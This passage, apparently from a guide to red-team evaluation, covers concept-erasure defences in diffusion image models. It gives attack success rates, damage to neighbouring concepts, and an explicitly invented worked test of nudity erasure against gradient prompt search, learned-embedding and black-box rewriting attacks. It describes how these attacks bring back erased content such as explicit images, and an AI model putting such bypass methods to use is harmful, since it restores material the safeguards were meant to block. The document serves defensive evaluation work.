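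A defence can look successful when it has badly damaged the generator. When Meng and colleagues used SalUn, which retrains the weights most closely tied to a concept, to erase crayon drawings, the style appeared in only 1.4% of pictures. But FID rose from 21 to 221, so the damage went far beyond the crayon style. UnlearnDiffAtk still brought the style back for 51% of prompts.

Neither CLIP score nor FID has a fixed pass mark. ESD's CLIP score was about 31 when Meng and colleagues tested it and about 25 when Chen and colleagues did. FID also depends on the captions and the number of pictures, so a tester should run the unprotected model on the same captions.

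### Damage to other subjects

Erasing a subject does most of its damage to closely related subjects, which everyday captions rarely mention. A more direct test is to prompt the model for other subjects by name and check whether a classifier recognises them in the images. Lu and colleagues found that STEREO, which had resisted learned embeddings far better than UCE, kept only 52.8% accuracy on unrelated concepts, against 75.0% for UCE.

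*You Can't Have It Both Ways* tested 13 methods by erasing dogs, bears, horses, cats and castles in turn, and assessed neighbouring and unrelated subjects separately. The last two columns give accuracy as a share of the original model's. "Indirect prompts" describe the erased subject's usual surroundings without naming it.

| Method | Erased when named | Returned under indirect prompts | Neighbours kept | Unrelated subjects kept |
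|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 80.6% | 10.5% | 88.6% | 99.3% |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5% | 9.0% | 71.5% | 99.4% |
| RECE | 99.4% | 3.0% | 56.1% | 93.5% |
| STEREO | 99.8% | 3.5% | 18.0% | 70.8% |

AdvUnlearn damages neighbouring concepts more than UCE does, although the two look equally harmless on unrelated subjects. No method in the study achieved more than 90% erasure while preserving more than 80% of neighbouring concepts. STEREO did about 70% as well as UCE on unrelated subjects in both studies, which is good evidence that the loss is real.

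The paper also offers a proof that some damage is unavoidable:

$$\gamma\ \ge\ \frac{\kappa\,(1-\varepsilon)}{L}$$

Here *γ* is the average change that erasure causes in the model's internal activity on prompts about other concepts. The overlap *κ* is the share of the erased concept's activity that other concepts also produce, *ε* is the highest chance that any prompt brings the concept back, and *L* is how strongly a change in activity can affect the picture. If the concepts overlap at all, perfect erasure must also change the model's activity on other concepts.

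The result is weaker than it sounds, partly because some neighbours are examples of the erased concept. The neighbours of "dog" include puppies and labradors, and those of "horse" include mares. For horses the estimated overlap is 0.81, and mares alone account for 0.78. Someone erasing horses would expect to lose mares too, so some of this "damage" is thorough erasure. Castles are a fairer test because their neighbours include palaces, which aren't castles. STEREO kept only 32% of the castle neighbours. The proof also treats an overlap with 80% of the erased concept's activity as if it affected 80% of prompts about everything else, which requires a strong extra assumption.

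Testers should choose the neighbouring concepts before seeing the results and report each one separately. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) does this for cartoon characters. When its method erased Snoopy and Mickey Mouse together, it preserved every other subject better than an earlier method had but erased Mickey less well, a difference that an average would have hidden. For nudity, the neighbours include ordinary body parts. Chen and colleagues found that SalUn suppressed feet, armpits and bellies even more than breasts, buttocks and genitals, apparently because it had learned to associate the whole body with nudity.

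### An invented evaluation

All the figures in this example are invented. A developer has erased nudity from a diffusion model and is deciding whether to release the weights or offer the model through a website that accepts only text.

The tester collects 200 requests that all produced explicit pictures on the original model. After erasure, 8 of them (4%) still do so without any attack. The tester then runs three attacks on every request. The two white-box attacks get 500 search steps per request, and the black-box attack gets 50 calls. Each attack produces one final picture per request, on a new seed. Two people check all 600 pictures and disagree about 18, which a third person settles.

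| Attack | Requests broken | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient prompt search | 30 | 15% | 11–21% |
| Learned embeddings | 110 | 55% | 48–62% |
| Black-box rewriting | 24 | 12% | 8–17% |
| Either of the two text attacks | 42 | 21% | 16–27% |
| Any of the three | 124 | 62% | 55–68% |

The average of the three success rates is 27%, but an attacker who can try all three methods would succeed on 62% of the requests. Testing with weak attacks also lowers the average, which makes the defence look stronger than it is. Adding a fourth attack that never worked would lower the average to 20.5%, but the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeds would stay at 62%.

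The three separate totals are not enough to calculate the 62%. The combined figure could be from 55% to 82%, depending on how much the attacks' successes overlap, so the tester has to record the outcome of each attack on each request. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), the paper that introduced AutoAttack, found that attacks with similar success rates on a classifier can succeed on different inputs.

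A combined rate can never be lower than the rate of its best single attack on the same requests, so readers can check one against the other. Meng and colleagues report a combined rate of 76% against Concept Ablating, another erasure method, although learned embeddings alone succeeded 100% of the time in their main test. The combined test used a different set of prompts, which may explain the discrepancy but also means that the two figures can't be compared directly.

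For an open-weight release, the relevant figure is 62%, which is a minimum because someone with the weights could also retrain the model. For the website, the relevant figure is 21%, since visitors can't submit a learned embedding. This is a cautious estimate because the prompt search used gradients that visitors don't have. The 12% is closer to what they could manage on their own with 50 calls. If the developer adds filters to the website, the tester should rerun the text attacks with the filters on.

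The tester also sends 200 everyday requests and 200 harmless ones close to the erased subject, such as swimwear, medical drawings and classical sculpture. The original model draws 180 of the first group correctly and 170 of the second. The erased model draws 176 and 102 correctly, which is 98% of the original's total on everyday requests but only 60% on the nearby ones. A swimwear shop could reasonably reject this model for that loss, while a travel magazine might accept it.

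### If no attack had succeeded

A clean result would have been weaker evidence than it looks. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a test with no failures should change someone's mind. Suppose the true failure rate is either a worrying *p*<sub>1</sub> or an acceptable *p*<sub>0</sub>. After *n* independent prompts without a failure, the odds in favour of the worrying rate are multiplied by:

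$$\Lambda=\left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^n$$

If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, 200 clean prompts cut the odds of the higher rate against the lower to about 37% of their starting value, and 458 cut them to a tenth. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, 520 clean prompts cut the odds only to 77% of their starting value, and about 4,600 are needed to cut them to a tenth.

Testers can get more evidence by choosing a better attack as well as by adding prompts. Kaur shows that each trial provides far more evidence when the attack usually works on weak systems and rarely on strong ones. An attack that works equally often on both provides no evidence of whether a system is weak or strong, however high its success rate.

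### What to report

Small omissions can make a result impossible to interpret. In a test by Komaei Koma and colleagues, Ring-A-Bell succeeded against one erased model in 0.20% of 4,000 pictures, made from 200 prompts with 20 seeds each. Those eight successes could have come from as few as one prompt or as many as eight, so the attack could have worked on anywhere from 0.5% to 4% of the prompts.

The judge's overall accuracy isn't enough to show whether two systems' measured failure rates can be compared. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both fail 50% of the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each. Its verdicts give failure rates of 46% and 60%, because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each system. They recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for every system and attack.

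The same defence can give different results depending on how it is applied. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) found that models still drew bear-like objects after developers erased teddy bears and related concepts all at once, but not after they erased them one by one.

The table lists what a report should include, using the invented evaluation as the example.

| What to report | Entry for the invented evaluation | Mistake a reader could make without it |
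|---|---|---|
| System and version | The erased model's exact weights and settings, with no filters | Applying the result to another version, or crediting the model with a filter's work |
| Attacker's access | Weights and gradients for two attacks; outputs only for rewriting | Assuming that a defence which stops outsiders also stops people with the weights |
| Input types | Text for two attacks; learned embeddings for one | Counting attacks that a website's visitors can't carry out |
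| Budget | 500 search steps or 50 calls per request | Mistaking an attack that stopped early for a strong defence |
| Prompts | 200 requests that worked on the original model, 4% of which still worked without an attack | Crediting the defence for prompts that were harmless anyway, or the attack for failures it didn't cause |
| Unit of counting | Requests, with one final picture per attack | Comparing a rate per picture with a rate per request |
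| Judge and its error | Two people checked every picture and disagreed on 3% | Counting missed violations as safe pictures, or false alarms as successful attacks |
| Uncertainty | 55–68% for any attack; 16–27% for text attacks | Treating the gap between 12% and 15% as proof that one attack is better |
| Cost to harmless use | 98% of ability kept on everyday requests; 60% on nearby ones | Choosing a defence that works by refusing or spoiling ordinary requests |
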